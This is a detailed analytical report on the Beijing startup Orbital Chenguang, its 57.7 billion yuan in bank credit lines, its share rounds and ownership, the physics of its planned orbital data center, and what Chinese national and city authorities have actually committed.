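# Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion in bank credit and its planned data center in orbit

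## The company, the April 2026 announcement and the basic terms

Orbital Chenguang (轨道辰光; full English name Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology Co., Ltd.) is a Beijing startup that plans to put AI data centers into orbit. On 20 April 2026 it announced that it had sold shares to investors in a Pre-A1 financing round for an undisclosed sum, and that twelve Chinese banks had offered it credit lines of 57.7 billion yuan, about $8.4 billion. A credit line is the most a bank says it may lend, and the bank hands over no money when it grants one. The company wants gigawatt-scale computing in low Earth orbit by 2035, but it had no satellite in space on the day of the announcement.

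China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* names the banks as Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of Communications, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, CITIC Bank, China Merchants Bank, China Minsheng Bank, Industrial Bank, Huaxia Bank, China Everbright Bank, Bank of Beijing and Bank of Hangzhou. They include some of China's largest state lenders and two city banks, and most are state-owned or state-linked. The article also lists eight buyers of shares, including Haisong Capital and Cathay Capital.

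Press descriptions of the bank money vary. Jones's *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines* (2026), in the trade publication SpaceNews, uses the term "credit lines". Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026), which drew on SpaceNews the same day, refers to "financing commitments", and China in Space used the word "financed" in its headline. Chinese business reporters were more exact. According to *轨道辰光近日完成新一轮融资* (2026), from the investment news outlet 投中网 (ChinaVenture), the company had signed strategic credit agreements with more than ten banks or received letters of intent from them. *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*, from 上海证券报 (Shanghai Securities News), uses almost the same wording. A letter of intent states only that a bank is willing to consider lending, normally subject to later approval. Neither outlet reports how much of the 57.7 billion yuan is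 covered by signed agreements and how much by letters of intent.

Orbital Chenguang did not disclose the size of the share sale, but one of its shareholders, Shanghai Shunhao New Materials Technology (顺灏股份), is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange and has to disclose such information. Its 4 April filing, *关于放弃参股公司优先认缴出资权暨关联交易的进展公告* (2026), reported that ten investors had agreed to pay 170 million yuan for new shares amounting to 14.5% of Orbital Chenguang. The filing does not name the round and gives two more investors than the published list, so the timing is the main evidence that this was Pre-A1. If it was, the round raised about $25 million and valued the company at roughly 1.17 billion yuan. The credit lines are about 340 times the amount raised and nearly 50 times the valuation.

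### Ownership and control

Orbital Chenguang was established in December 2024, according to the registry data in 金融界's *百度旗下基金等入股太空算力公司轨道辰光* (2026). Its registered business includes integrating satellite systems, processing remote-sensing data and making cloud computing equipment. Its legal representative, who can sign on the company's behalf, is Zhang Zheyu. Zhang Shancong, the chairman and chief scientist, also heads the Astro-future Institute of Space Technology (星辰未来空间技术研究院), a Beijing research institute. Orbital Chenguang is the first business to come out of the institute. The Shanghai Securities News names the institute as the company's "actual controller", a Chinese legal term for whoever can direct a company, whether or not they own shares in it.

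The institute does not, in fact, appear among them. The filing of 4 April sets out who would own what once the 170 million yuan had come in:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| Xingkong Chuangxin (星空创新) | 25.8% |
| Shanghai Shunhao (顺灏股份) | 23.8% |
| Xinggui Chuanghe (星轨创合) | 21.5% |
| Xingyan Chuanghe (星研创合) | 6.4% |
| Chunchen Xingji (椿辰星迹) | 4.4% |
| Lenovo's fund for small and medium-sized companies | 3.6% |
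| Chunchen Guangji (椿辰光迹) | 2.1% |
| Other new investors | 12.4% |

Xingkong Chuangxin, Xinggui Chuanghe and Xingyan Chuanghe signed the agreement as guarantors alongside Zhang Shancong and Zhang Zheyu, which suggests that the three are on the founders' side. The three together held 53.7% of the company. The institute's stake is indirect and presumably runs through one or more of them. Share sales in May and June then raised the company's registered capital to about 10.02 million yuan. If the three bought nothing in those rounds, their joint holding has fallen to just under half.

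In the agreement, the company and its guarantors promised the investors that neither the nature of the research institute nor its indirect shareholding would obstruct the company's future dealings on the capital markets. If either does, they must get the institute to reorganize its holding or sell it. The investors evidently had a stock market listing in mind and thought the institute might have to give up control first.

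Shanghai Shunhao is Orbital Chenguang's largest outside owner. Its *Progress Announcement on Capital Increase and Related Transactions* (2026) puts its early 2026 investment at about 75 million yuan, which brought its holding to 27.8% before the April round diluted it. Shanghai Shunhao and the Lenovo fund were already shareholders when the new investors signed, although China in Space called the April round Orbital Chenguang's first.

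### The institute and the city of Beijing

Two Beijing city government bodies back the institute: the municipal science and technology commission and the administration of Zhongguancun, the capital's technology district. On 27 November 2025 they held a conference to present the institute's plan for a space data center. *Beijing Institute to Build China’s First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025) reports that Gong Weimi, a deputy director of the Zhongguancun administration, promised there that the city would increase its support. Gong did not say by how much. Earlier funding for the institute from Lenovo and the city totaled at least 140 million yuan, according to China in Space. The government support described here is municipal, and Gong's promise does not commit the national government.

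The institute works with a consortium of companies and research organizations. The consortium's 24 original members signed a working agreement and helped build the first test satellite, Chenguang-1. At its second conference, on 27 November 2026, the consortium announced that it had grown to 54 members. They now cover satellite manufacture, launch, tracking and control, and applications, according to 张 (2026) in *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天”*, a report for the Beijing News. A municipal key laboratory for computing in space opened at the conference and offered consortium members its first research grants, for work on subjects including power supply and cooling. Orbital Chenguang has a separate agreement with the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen to study energy management for larger stations.

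A long membership list shows that many Chinese space firms want to be associated with the project, but it is modest evidence because joining costs them much less than building a satellite would.

### Orbit, power and computing

A data center on the ground is a building full of servers, with a power supply and cooling equipment. An orbital data center does the same job on a satellite, or on a larger structure that spacecraft assemble in orbit. Solar panels supply the electricity, radiators emit the heat as infrared radiation, and radio or laser links carry the data. The argument for putting data centers in orbit is mostly about energy. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia report, describes the strain that AI's power demand puts on electricity grids and presents near-continuous sunlight in orbit as a possible way to avoid it.

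Such a facility could do two kinds of work, and Chinese planners have a phrase for each. *Tianshu tiansuan* (天数天算), "space data, space computing", means processing data that satellites collect, for instance picking out ships in an image before sending anything down. *Dishu tiansuan* (地数天算), "ground data, space computing", means processing requests from users on Earth in orbit and sending back the answers. A commercial rival to ordinary data centers would have to do the second kind on a large scale.

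Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 kilometers above the surface, and the institute plans to put its stations at 700 to 800 kilometers. A satellite at that height moves at about 7.5 kilometers a second and circles the planet in roughly 100 minutes. In an ordinary orbit it can spend about a third of each lap in the Earth's shadow, which would seriously hamper a solar-powered station.

The planned stations would avoid most of the Earth's shadow by flying in a dawn-dusk orbit. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the extra pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of a satellite's orbit. At this height, an orbit that passes nearly over the poles, tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, turns by almost one degree a day. The direction of sunlight shifts by the same amount as the Earth moves around the Sun, so the orbit keeps a nearly constant angle to the Sun all year. Engineers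 call this a sun-synchronous orbit. A dawn-dusk orbit is a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the boundary between day and night, which keeps the satellite in sunlight except for short passes through shadow during part of the year.

The size of a data center is usually given in watts, which measure the rate at which something uses or supplies energy. An electric kettle uses about 2,000 watts, or 2 kilowatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, which is how much a very large AI data center on the ground uses. The Shanghai Securities News describes the eventual system as several stations, each with about one gigawatt of power and room for around a million processor cards, or about one kilowatt per card. China in Space puts the number of spacecraft at sixteen. Chenguang-1 has a peak power of 6 kilowatts, about as much as three kettles use. Reaching one gigawatt would take about 167,000 satellites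 of that power.

The Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) article *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026) rates Chenguang-1 at 25,000 TOPS (trillion operations a second), or 25 POPS, in the INT4 format. INT4 uses whole numbers with only sixteen possible values. Chips can perform many more operations a second on such short numbers than on longer, more exact ones, so the rating is higher than it would be in a more precise format. Before the launch, Zhang Shancong said the satellite's capacity was roughly that of one server on the ground, which "objectively speaking" was not large.

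Reports on the project sometimes mix units. For the first constellation of satellites, the Shanghai Securities News gives a target of 1,000 POPS, while Tang gives 1,000 PFlops. A PFlop is a quadrillion operations a second on floating-point numbers, whose decimal point can move. These operations are usually more demanding than INT4 operations, so the two targets would be equivalent only if they used the same numerical precision. Confusing the units can throw off a comparison with a ground data center by a factor of several.

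### From the first conference to the second

The project's public record so far covers a single year.

- **27 November 2025:** Beijing officials present the plan for a space data center.
- **13 January 2026:** Shanghai Shunhao's board approves an investment of about 75 million yuan in Orbital Chenguang.
- **4 April 2026:** Shanghai Shunhao discloses the agreement for 170 million yuan of new shares.
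- **20 April 2026:** Orbital Chenguang announces the Pre-A1 round and the 57.7 billion yuan in credit lines.
- **Late May 2026:** Four investment funds, including two of the city's industry funds, buy shares.
- **Late June 2026:** The company announces another round, with Baidu's venture fund among the buyers.
- **24 July 2026:** A Kinetica-1 rocket carries Chenguang-1 into orbit.
- **27 November 2026:** The institute opens the satellite to outside users, and the consortium grows to 54 members.

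The launch date comes from DoNews' *北京发布太空数据中心在轨试验平台* (2026), a news brief that the site labels as machine-written, so it deserves a little caution. The date does match newspaper reports in November of a satellite already working in orbit. It is some months later than the institute expected in November 2025, when it planned to launch around the turn of the year.

### The order of checks

To judge whether the headline is credible, it helps to start with the money, because the other figures are easier to assess once it is clear how much of the 57.7 billion yuan any bank is obliged to lend. The next question is who has decided what, since news reports tend to confuse a line in a national plan, a city's promise and a budget. The construction plan then gives dates and sizes to compare with the results from Chenguang-1, the only hardware the project has flown.

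None of that settles whether a data center in orbit is a sound idea. The engineering could work even if the letters of intent bind no bank, and a fully paid loan would not solve technical problems such as the weight of the radiators. The next sections therefore examine the physics, especially the claims about sunlight and cooling, and the choice of computing tasks, since only some can run over a low-bandwidth link to the ground. They then cover launch capacity and the room left in a popular orbit. Cost comes after these because it depends on the weight of the hardware, the price of launching it and how long it lasts. The last section compares the project with American ones, which helps separate Orbital Chenguang's own difficulties from those anyone would meet in building a data center in orbit.

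## What the $8.4 billion in bank credit commits anyone to

On the published evidence, no bank is obliged to lend Orbital Chenguang any of the 57.7 billion yuan. Press reports name the banks and give the total, but not the amount from each bank, the interest rates or the dates by which the company could borrow. Chinese banks usually sign the kind of documents described in these reports well before they decide on a loan.

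Some reports make the financing sound more certain than others do. The financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) ran the 上海证券报 article under a summary that did not mention the letters of intent, only bank credit of more than 57.7 billion yuan. SpaceNews accurately described the credit lines as potential financing. Semafor wrote that the company had "secured" its commitments and called them "the funding".

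In banking, a commitment is a promise the bank must keep if the customer meets the conditions. Some credit lines include such a promise, but many don't, and letters of intent normally don't. "Funding", like "financed" in the China in Space headline, ordinarily means that a company has received the money. A careful English version would be that twelve banks have signed agreements or letters under which Orbital Chenguang may apply to borrow up to 57.7 billion yuan.

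### From a credit line to a loan

The banks offered *shouxin* (授信), literally "granting credit", a term that covers more than loans. Guidelines that China's banking regulator issued in 2004 on how banks should vet business customers also include trade finance, guarantees, letters of credit and promises to lend. A company can therefore use its credit line without borrowing any cash, for example by asking the bank to guarantee its payments to a rocket supplier. The bank would then pay only if the company failed to.

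A company and a bank's local branch often start by signing a strategic cooperation agreement, which typically states a large round ceiling and leaves each loan to a separate contract. Bank staff then examine the company's accounts, rate its credit and set an internal limit on how much risk the bank will accept. This limit is an instruction to the bank's own employees, who review it regularly, and the bank can lower it if the company's position gets worse.

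Banks conduct another review when a company asks to borrow the money. Satellites and ground stations are long-lived equipment, so a loan to build them would probably count as a fixed-asset loan. China's bank regulator, the National Financial Regulatory Administration, brought rules for such loans into force in July 2024. They require a bank to assess the project itself, including its permits, its other sources of funding and the income expected to repay the debt. Orbital Chenguang would have to show who will pay for computing in orbit, and how much.

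Orbital Chenguang would also need far more money from shareholders to borrow the full amount. Chinese rules require the owners of an investment project to put in a minimum share of its cost, which is 20% for most industries. The bank has to check that they put this money in at the same pace as it pays out the loan. If the 20% minimum applied to an orbital data center, the owners would have to put in at least 14.4 billion yuan to go with 57.7 billion yuan of loans. The April share sale raised 170 million yuan, about one eighty-fifth of the owners' minimum.

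Banks often ask a young company for security, either collateral they can sell if the borrower stops paying or a guarantee from someone richer. Another operator could take over the land, building and servers of a data center on the ground, but a satellite is much harder to resell, and the bank can't retrieve it. For a large loan, a guarantee from a state-owned company would probably be worth more to the bank than a claim on the hardware.

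The bank becomes bound to lend when it signs a loan contract, or a separate written commitment that fixes the amount and terms. Under Article 671 of China's Civil Code, a lender that fails to provide the agreed sum on the agreed date must compensate the borrower for its losses. A letter of intent rarely gives the company that claim. In its December 2023 interpretation of the code, the Supreme People's Court ruled that a letter is not even a preliminary contract if it expresses only an intention to deal, with no promise to conclude a contract within a set period.

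After signing a loan contract, the borrower draws the money in stages and must meet conditions before each one. For fixed-asset loans, the bank must pay the supplier directly whenever a single payment exceeds 10 million yuan, so it would see the satellite and launch invoices before paying them.

Repayment, the last step, may be the hardest for this company. The 2024 rules set ten years as the normal maximum for a fixed-asset loan, and a longer one generally needs approval from the bank's head office. A ten-year loan signed in 2027 would fall due two years after Orbital Chenguang's target date for its gigawatt-scale system. Interest payments would start much earlier. If the company borrowed the full 57.7 billion yuan at an illustrative rate of 3%, it would owe about 1.7 billion yuan in interest a year, more than the April investors thought the entire company was worth.

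The electric car maker NIO gives some idea of how much of an announced credit line a company borrows. In July 2020 its Chinese unit, which investors led by the city of Hefei had just rescued, announced 10.4 billion yuan of credit from six banks. At the end of that year, NIO reported 1.55 billion yuan of short-term borrowings. Even if all of it came from the six banks, it was only about 15% of the credit announced.

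The comparison is rough. NIO may also have used its lines for guarantees and payment bills, which do not appear as borrowings, and it raised so much by selling shares that year that it needed loans less. NIO had about 16 billion yuan of revenue in 2020. Orbital Chenguang has a test satellite that opened to outside users only in late November 2026, so its banks have much less to lend against.

### Who owns the twelve banks

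Semafor's phrase "state-owned or -linked" easily fits eleven of the twelve banks, but they are tied to different government bodies, several of which are cities or provinces.

| Bank | Main owners | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | Central Huijin (the central government's holding company for banks) and the Ministry of Finance | Central |
| Agricultural Bank of China | Central Huijin and the Ministry of Finance | Central |
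| Bank of Communications | Ministry of Finance, followed by HSBC | Central |
| CITIC Bank | CITIC Group, a state-owned conglomerate | Central |
| China Everbright Bank | China Everbright Group, a state-owned conglomerate | Central |
| China Merchants Bank | China Merchants Group, state-owned, with roughly 30% | Central, without a majority |
| Shanghai Pudong Development Bank | Shanghai International Group, owned by the city | Local, without a majority |
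| Industrial Bank | Fujian province, through a finance company | Local, without a majority |
| Huaxia Bank | Shougang Group, a steelmaker owned by the city of Beijing, followed by State Grid | Local and central |
| Bank of Beijing | ING of the Netherlands is the largest single holder; Beijing city companies hold more between them | Local |
| Bank of Hangzhou | Companies owned by the city of Hangzhou | Local |
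| China Minsheng Bank | Dajia Insurance is the largest holder; private companies own much of the rest | Indirect |

Minsheng is the hardest of the banks to classify. It is fair to call it state-linked because of one large shareholder, but it isn't state-owned. Private companies founded it in 1996 as China's first national bank with mainly private owners. The insurer Anbang later built up the largest stake. The government took control of Anbang in 2018 and moved the stake to a new company, Dajia Insurance, whose main owner is a rescue fund for the insurance industry.

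A credit line from a state-owned bank is not a government guarantee. Each bank has its own capital and loan committees, and its managers answer for bad loans. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China Construction Bank (CCB) and Postal Savings Bank, three of China's six largest state-owned commercial banks, are not on the list. Neither is China Development Bank, the government's policy bank for long-term infrastructure. If Beijing had already decided to pay for orbital data centers as national infrastructure, China Development Bank would be an obvious lender. Its absence is weak evidence, since it could join later, but it is consistent with the project still looking for its main source of money.

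### Why a bank would sign

Banks in China are under pressure to support technology companies. In October 2023 the country's top financial policy meeting listed "technology finance" first among five priorities for the sector. The central bank also offers low-interest funds to banks that lend to technology firms, and in May 2025 it expanded that program to 800 billion yuan. A bank receives those funds only after it has made a loan, so a letter of intent alone doesn't qualify. But the letter puts the bank in a position to lend later, and it gives a branch manager some activity to report before then.

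Local ties probably matter as well. The city of Beijing backs the institute and, through its companies, owns large stakes in Bank of Beijing and Huaxia Bank. The other banks all want deposits and business from the city and its companies. These ties don't prove that an official asked any bank to sign, and the banks had enough reason to sign without being asked.

Signing also requires little capital from the banks. China's capital rules, which have followed the international Basel standards since January 2024, make a bank hold capital in proportion to its risks. A promise to lend that the bank can cancel at any time without conditions counts at only 10% of its face value, and other lending commitments generally count at 40%. Split equally, the 57.7 billion yuan comes to about 4.8 billion yuan per bank. With a capital requirement of 10.5%, a bank would need about 500 million yuan of capital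 behind a loan of that size to an ordinary company, about 50 million behind a cancelable credit line, and none behind a letter that doesn't commit it to anything.

China in Space gave the credit much more weight, as a sign that Chinese institutions are serious about computing in orbit. That reading is reasonable, because twelve banks let a startup with no satellite in space use their names, and a bank that expected the project to fail within a year would have had reason to decline. The credit lines could be useful even if the company never borrows a large sum. A satellite factory or launch company may give better terms to a customer whose bank will guarantee payment, and a company that a bank has already vetted can usually get a loan approved faster.

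China's financial system also makes it easier than elsewhere to turn a credit limit into actual loans, because the state owns or influences most of the lenders, sets their priorities and can supply the missing guarantee. Chinese banks lent enormous sums for high-speed railways long before many of the lines had passengers. If the national government backed orbital computing in the same way, Orbital Chenguang would have an advantage over any rival that still had to find a group of banks familiar with its business.

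The railway loans, though, went to a state-owned borrower backed by the central government's credit. Orbital Chenguang has city backing and a majority of private or mixed shareholders, and no published report names a guarantor. China in Space quotes only one financier in support of the project, Chen Liguang of Haisong Capital, who had just bought shares and so had an interest in its success. The article quotes no bankers. The credit lines are decent evidence that large banks are willing to talk to the company, but poor evidence of how much they will lend, because a bank commits itself to little by raising the ceiling.

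### The money investors have put in

Share sales are a better guide to what people will risk on the project, because buyers give the company money it can spend and lose that money if it fails. The bank credit is vague about its terms, but the contract for the April round, set out in Shanghai Shunhao's filing of 4 April, states the sum, the number of shares and the conditions for payment. Once Orbital Chenguang had met those conditions and asked for payment, the investors had ten working days to pay in full. If the company then failed to register the new shares on time, the investors could cancel the contract, and the company and its founders would have two working days to return the money.

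The contract also allows Orbital Chenguang to spend the money only on research, production, equipment and its main business. The company may not use it to repay its own debts or those of its shareholders unless the shareholders agree unanimously. A bank that lent to the company therefore could not count on this capital for repayment and would have to rely on future revenue or later investors.

The published list of buyers in the Pre-A1 round has eight names: Haisong Capital, Cathay Capital, Inno Angel Fund, Anhui Xinhua Group, Zhike Industrial Investment, Kunlun Capital, Lizhe Fund and an investment arm of the broker CSC Financial (中信建投). China in Space translates 中信建投 as CITIC Securities, which is a different broker. The filing lists ten investors, who paid 170 million yuan in total. One of them, Chunchen Guangji, a partnership related to Shanghai Shunhao, paid 25 million yuan.

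Shanghai Shunhao and Chunchen Xingji, another related partnership, appear to have been the only buyers of shares in the previous round. Shanghai Shunhao says it invested about 75 million yuan in early 2026 and Chunchen Xingji invested 20 million. Over the two rounds, Shanghai Shunhao and its related partnerships supplied about 120 million of 265 million yuan, or 45%.

In late May, four funds tied to the city of Beijing bought stakes in Orbital Chenguang. They were the city's artificial intelligence industry fund, its fund for commercial space and the low-altitude economy, a venture fund of the Capital Science and Technology Development Group, and a fund for turning research from Zhongguancun Science City into products. These investments put city government money at risk, not money from the national budget. Investors in the next round, in late June, included Baidu's venture arm, 工融顺禧, 建信北京,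 国科投资, 毅达资本, 华强资本 and 飞图创投, according to 投中网. 工融顺禧 has ties to ICBC, and 建信北京 has ties to CCB.

Two of the biggest state banking groups put money into the company through investment units, but neither group's bank is on the list of twelve lenders. An investment unit can accept a high chance of losing everything for a small chance of a very large gain. A lender earns only interest if the company succeeds, so it needs to be fairly sure of repayment. Buying shares in a company at this stage is therefore more natural than lending to it.

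投中网 noted that state investors, industrial companies and policy funds had all bought into the company within a short time, which it considered rare in the commercial space business. The company did not publish how much it raised in its May and June rounds, but the amounts can be estimated from the company register.

A Chinese company's registered capital rises whenever it issues new shares, but the increase can be much smaller than the amount investors paid. When the April investors paid 170 million yuan, only 1.35 million went into registered capital. The other 168.65 million went into a separate account called the capital reserve (资本公积). The change in registered capital therefore understates the money raised in April by a factor of about 126. The company's total registered capital of 10 million yuan also understates how much it has raised since it was founded.

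Registered capital is still useful as a count of shares. In the earlier round, Chunchen Xingji paid about 84 yuan for each yuan of new registered capital, which valued the company at about 665 million yuan including the new money. Within a few months the price rose by half, to about 126 yuan in April, which valued the company at 1 billion yuan before the April investors' money was added.

Registry data from 金融界 show registered capital of about 9.54 million yuan before the June round and 10.02 million after it. The May funds therefore bought about 2.5% of the company and the June investors about 4.8%, assuming the company sold no other shares in between. At April's price, the May funds would have paid 30 million yuan and the June investors 60 million.

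| Round in 2026 | Registered capital afterwards | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 7.95 million yuan | 95 million yuan |
| April | 9.30 million yuan | 170 million yuan |
| May | about 9.54 million yuan | not published; about 30 million at April's price |
| June | about 10.02 million yuan | not published; about 60 million at April's price |

Both estimates are almost exactly round numbers, which is weak evidence that the May and June investors paid April's price, since double the price would also give round numbers. If they did pay April's price, the four rounds brought in about 355 million yuan, or $52 million. If they paid three times April's price per share, the total would be about 535 million yuan, still less than 1% of the credit figure.

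A few hundred million yuan is a respectable sum for a company less than two years old and may well pay for several more test satellites, but it is a very small base for borrowing billions. How much hardware the full 57.7 billion yuan would buy depends on launch prices and the weight of the satellites, both covered later.

### What Shanghai Shunhao tells its own investors

Shanghai Shunhao, which mainly makes packaging paper and printed products, has given the fullest public account of the risks. Chinese stock exchanges require a listed company to explain itself when its share price moves sharply. Shanghai Shunhao's share price rose by over 20% more than the market in three trading days between 26 and 30 November 2026. The conference on the Beijing space data center took place in that period, and news came out that American regulators had approved a SpaceX plan for up to a million data center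 satellites.

Shanghai Shunhao's response, *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), is much less enthusiastic than the press coverage of the fundraising. It describes Orbital Chenguang as a startup that is not yet profitable, in an early-stage industry. Shanghai Shunhao says that offering tests on Chenguang-1 to universities, research institutes and companies is ordinary business for the startup and will have no direct effect on Shanghai Shunhao in the short term. The announcement also warns that commercial use may take a long time and may fall short of expectations. It lists component reliability, cooling limits, power supply and data-link bandwidth among the unsolved problems.

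Shanghai Shunhao's filing does not mention the 57.7 billion yuan or any bank loan. If Orbital Chenguang had started to borrow on a large scale to build satellites, the filing would have been a natural place to say so. Shanghai Shunhao owned more than a fifth of Orbital Chenguang and had little reason to understate good news about it. Shanghai Shunhao's own shares were trading at about 167 times annual earnings, against 21 times for the paper industry, and part of that price presumably reflected hopes for computing in space. The filing's gloomy tone does not prove that the project is in trouble, because listed companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves.

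Shareholders had pressed the company on the same subject at an online meeting on 16 September. One said commercial use was five to ten years away and asked how management judged the risk. According to Shanghai Shunhao's record of the meeting, management replied that it was firmly optimistic about the startup, that the company had bought its shares in the startup with its own funds, and that it was monitoring the investment. It referred the shareholder to the company's announcement of 14 January, number 2026-004, for the risks. Asked when the second satellite would launch, management said only that Orbital Chenguang would publish such news itself.

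Shanghai Shunhao does not seem to have lent the startup money either. A listed company has to publish a table of what related companies owe it. Shanghai Shunhao's table for the first half of the year, 顺灏股份's *2026年半年度非经营性资金占用及其他关联资金往来情况汇总表* (2026), shows about 312 million yuan outstanding at the end of June. The debtors are subsidiaries and affiliates in businesses such as paper, printing and tobacco products, and Orbital Chenguang is not among them. The table covers only money owed to Shanghai Shunhao, so it cannot rule out a bank loan to the startup.

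### Signs that the banks are lending

The clearest sign that the company has borrowed money would be an announcement that names one bank, one amount and one purpose, such as a loan of 500 million yuan to build a particular batch of satellites. A company with such a loan can normally also say when it must repay it. A new combined total for all the banks would be little evidence of borrowing, even if it were larger.

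Security for a loan is often publicly recorded. If the founders pledge their shares to a bank, the pledge goes into the company register, where the business-data services that reported the June share sale would find it. Pledges of equipment or future customer payments go into the central bank's online registry. A guarantee from Shanghai Shunhao would be even easier to find, because a listed company must disclose guarantees for other companies' debts. A bank can lend a modest sum without a pledge, so the absence of one would not prove that there was no loan.

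Shanghai Shunhao's annual report for 2026 is due by the end of April 2027. If it gives figures for Orbital Chenguang's assets and debts, a jump in the debts could mean the company has drawn on its bank credit, although some of them might be unpaid bills or advance payments from customers. A stock market listing by Orbital Chenguang would provide the best evidence, because the prospectus would have to set out the company's bank loans, and Chinese companies commonly state in such documents how much of their credit they have used.

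In the meantime, large orders would suggest that the company is using the bank credit. It cannot spend billions of yuan without contracts for satellites, chips and rockets, and some of its suppliers are likely to be listed companies with disclosure duties. If orders stay within the few hundred million yuan that shareholders have put in, the simplest explanation will be that the credit is still mostly unused.

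## What the Chinese state has decided about computing in space

On the public record up to early December 2026, China's national government has not decided to build or pay for an orbital data center. It has begun a feasibility study, and industry ministry officials have promised to support research and work on policy. The city of Beijing has gone further and made the space data center one of its science priorities for 2026 to 2030. A state-owned rocket maker was the source of the plan for gigawatt-scale computing in orbit that headlines in January 2026 attributed to China.

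These announcements differ in how far they commit the state. The national legislature approves the five-year plan, and ministries and provinces then write their own plans to fit it. Ministries also issue formal policy documents, which can set out who qualifies for support. A speech by an official hints at where policy is heading but obliges nobody to act. For a large state project, the decisive step is usually formal approval, or *lixiang* (立项), after which an agency can ask for a budget and sign contracts. No agency has announced such approval for a data center in orbit.

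### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The main text of China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not name orbital data centers in its chapters on industry, infrastructure and computing. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the full text on 13 March 2026. The Jamestown Foundation's *Five-Year Plan Focuses on Industrial System and Opening Up* describes such plans as an agenda for the entire national system. Companies and cities therefore search the text for wording that supports what they already want to do.

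Chapter 7 of the plan's Chinese text calls for better civil space infrastructure, coordinated systems for communications, navigation and remote sensing, and faster work on satellite internet in low orbit. In separate sentences, the same section sets out plans for a national computing network and more of "East Data, West Computing", a program that moves data center work to western provinces with plentiful power. A section of chapter 12 on computing facilities calls for large, efficient clusters planned together with green electricity, and for a study of whether to build very large AI clusters. Neither passage includes plans for computing in orbit.

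The closest match is in a box on priority industries. In Euclera's English translation, the entry for commercial spaceflight includes high-power energy systems, general-purpose computers for satellites, reusable rockets and mass production of satellites. An orbital data center would need all four, but so would other ambitious satellite projects. The entry also covers "active space defense", so it is not limited to commercial uses.

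The plan's "industries of the future" are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, AI in robots and other physical machines, and 6G. Space computing is not among them, although the government reserves the right to adjust the list.

The plan is often much more exact about things the state has decided to build. It calls for at least 100 gigawatts of offshore wind power and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power, but its entry on commercial spaceflight contains no figure for power, computing or satellites. Eight of the plan's 20 headline indicators are binding, meaning that governments are responsible for meeting them, and none of the 20 concerns space.

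The general rules for investment could help or hurt the project. Chapter 12 allows governments to buy computing services, so a city could buy them from an orbital data center without any new national policy. But chapter 7 requires infrastructure to run only moderately ahead of demand, and under chapter 16 officials are supposed to avoid premature and wasteful building. Officials could cite either chapter to refuse money for a data center in orbit.

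The project still falls within national policy even though the text does not mention it, because aerospace and AI are both priorities. In his annual report to the legislature on 5 March 2026, Premier Li Qiang listed space among the industries the government wants to build up (*China has declared the space industry a strategic "pivot industry"*, 2026). Li also encouraged state-owned companies to offer "application scenarios", which in practice means letting newer firms try their products on real work. This can give a startup its first customers.

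### What the industry ministry promised in April

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) made its best-known statement on computing in space at the 2026 Space Computing Industry Conference in Yizhuang, Beijing, on 3 April. The speaker was Zhao Ce, deputy head of the ministry's department for information and communication development. The published accounts of Zhao's speech do not mention Orbital Chenguang, which announced its bank credit 17 days later.

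Zhao called for the country to "扎实有序推动太空算力产业发展", or promote the space computing industry in a solid and orderly way, according to *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育* (Cui, 2026) in Science and Technology Daily. Chinese officials often use "orderly" (有序) to describe how they want an industry to grow, without a rush of duplicate investment.

Zhao mostly proposed research and preparation. The ministry would study trends in the technology, consider policies to guide construction and use, and gradually write standards for hardware, software, networks and security. It would also encourage work on radiation-resistant chips and laser links between satellites. The uses Zhao suggested included real-time processing of satellite images, emergency communications and services for low-flying aircraft. The reports of the speech contain no budget, deadline or target for computing power.

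Ma (2026), in *Nation to advance space computing industry amid global race for tech edge*, reported in China Daily that China was "set to roll out policies", which is a stronger commitment than the Chinese wording. The Chinese verb, *mouhua* (谋划), means to plan or think something through. Cui introduces the proposals with "he suggested". Zhou's Xinhua report, *将算力“搬”上天，我国加快太空算力产业生态培育* (2026), is a little firmer and reports Zhao as saying that the ministry "will" do these things, but officials have yet to write the policies.

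A more senior official, MIIT vice minister Zhang Yunming, repeated the position on 21 April, the day after Orbital Chenguang's announcement. Asked about the computing industry at a government press conference, Zhang gave a long answer that included one sentence on space computing. According to the transcript in China Electronics News, Zhang said the ministry would support "forward-looking" research on space computing and develop the industry in an orderly way. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), an English summary, includes only the part about research.

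Zhang gave space one sentence, and the rest of the answer was about computing on the ground, where China had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing at the end of March. Tang gives a target of 1,000 PFlops, or one exaflop, for Orbital Chenguang's first constellation. If both figures use the same numerical precision, the constellation would add about 0.05% to China's existing capacity.

### The feasibility study

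The most important national step so far is a feasibility study for an "intelligent computing constellation" in space. Yu Guobin, another speaker at the Yizhuang conference, disclosed that the government had started the study, held a kick-off meeting and brought together a panel of experts. Yu is deputy director of the commercial space department at the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which is under MIIT.

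Reports differ on who leads the study. Cui names the China National Space Administration (CNSA), the civil space agency, while Xinhua's *China starts feasibility study for space-based intelligent computing constellation* (2026) names SASTIND. The difference matters little because CNSA operates within SASTIND. Either way, a national body with authority over space projects is running the study, so it carries more weight than the other statements made that day.

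A study of this kind, *lunzheng* (论证), normally comes before approval of a large state project. The experts can recommend that the state build the system, change it, wait or drop it. Yu gave no date for a result. On 31 August, Xinhua quoted Yu's April remarks in *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) but reported no outcome.

The reports also don't specify the constellation's design or builder. A constellation is a group of satellites that work together, whereas Orbital Chenguang eventually wants large stations. The study could support the company's approach or, just as well, a network of smaller satellites from a state-owned manufacturer.

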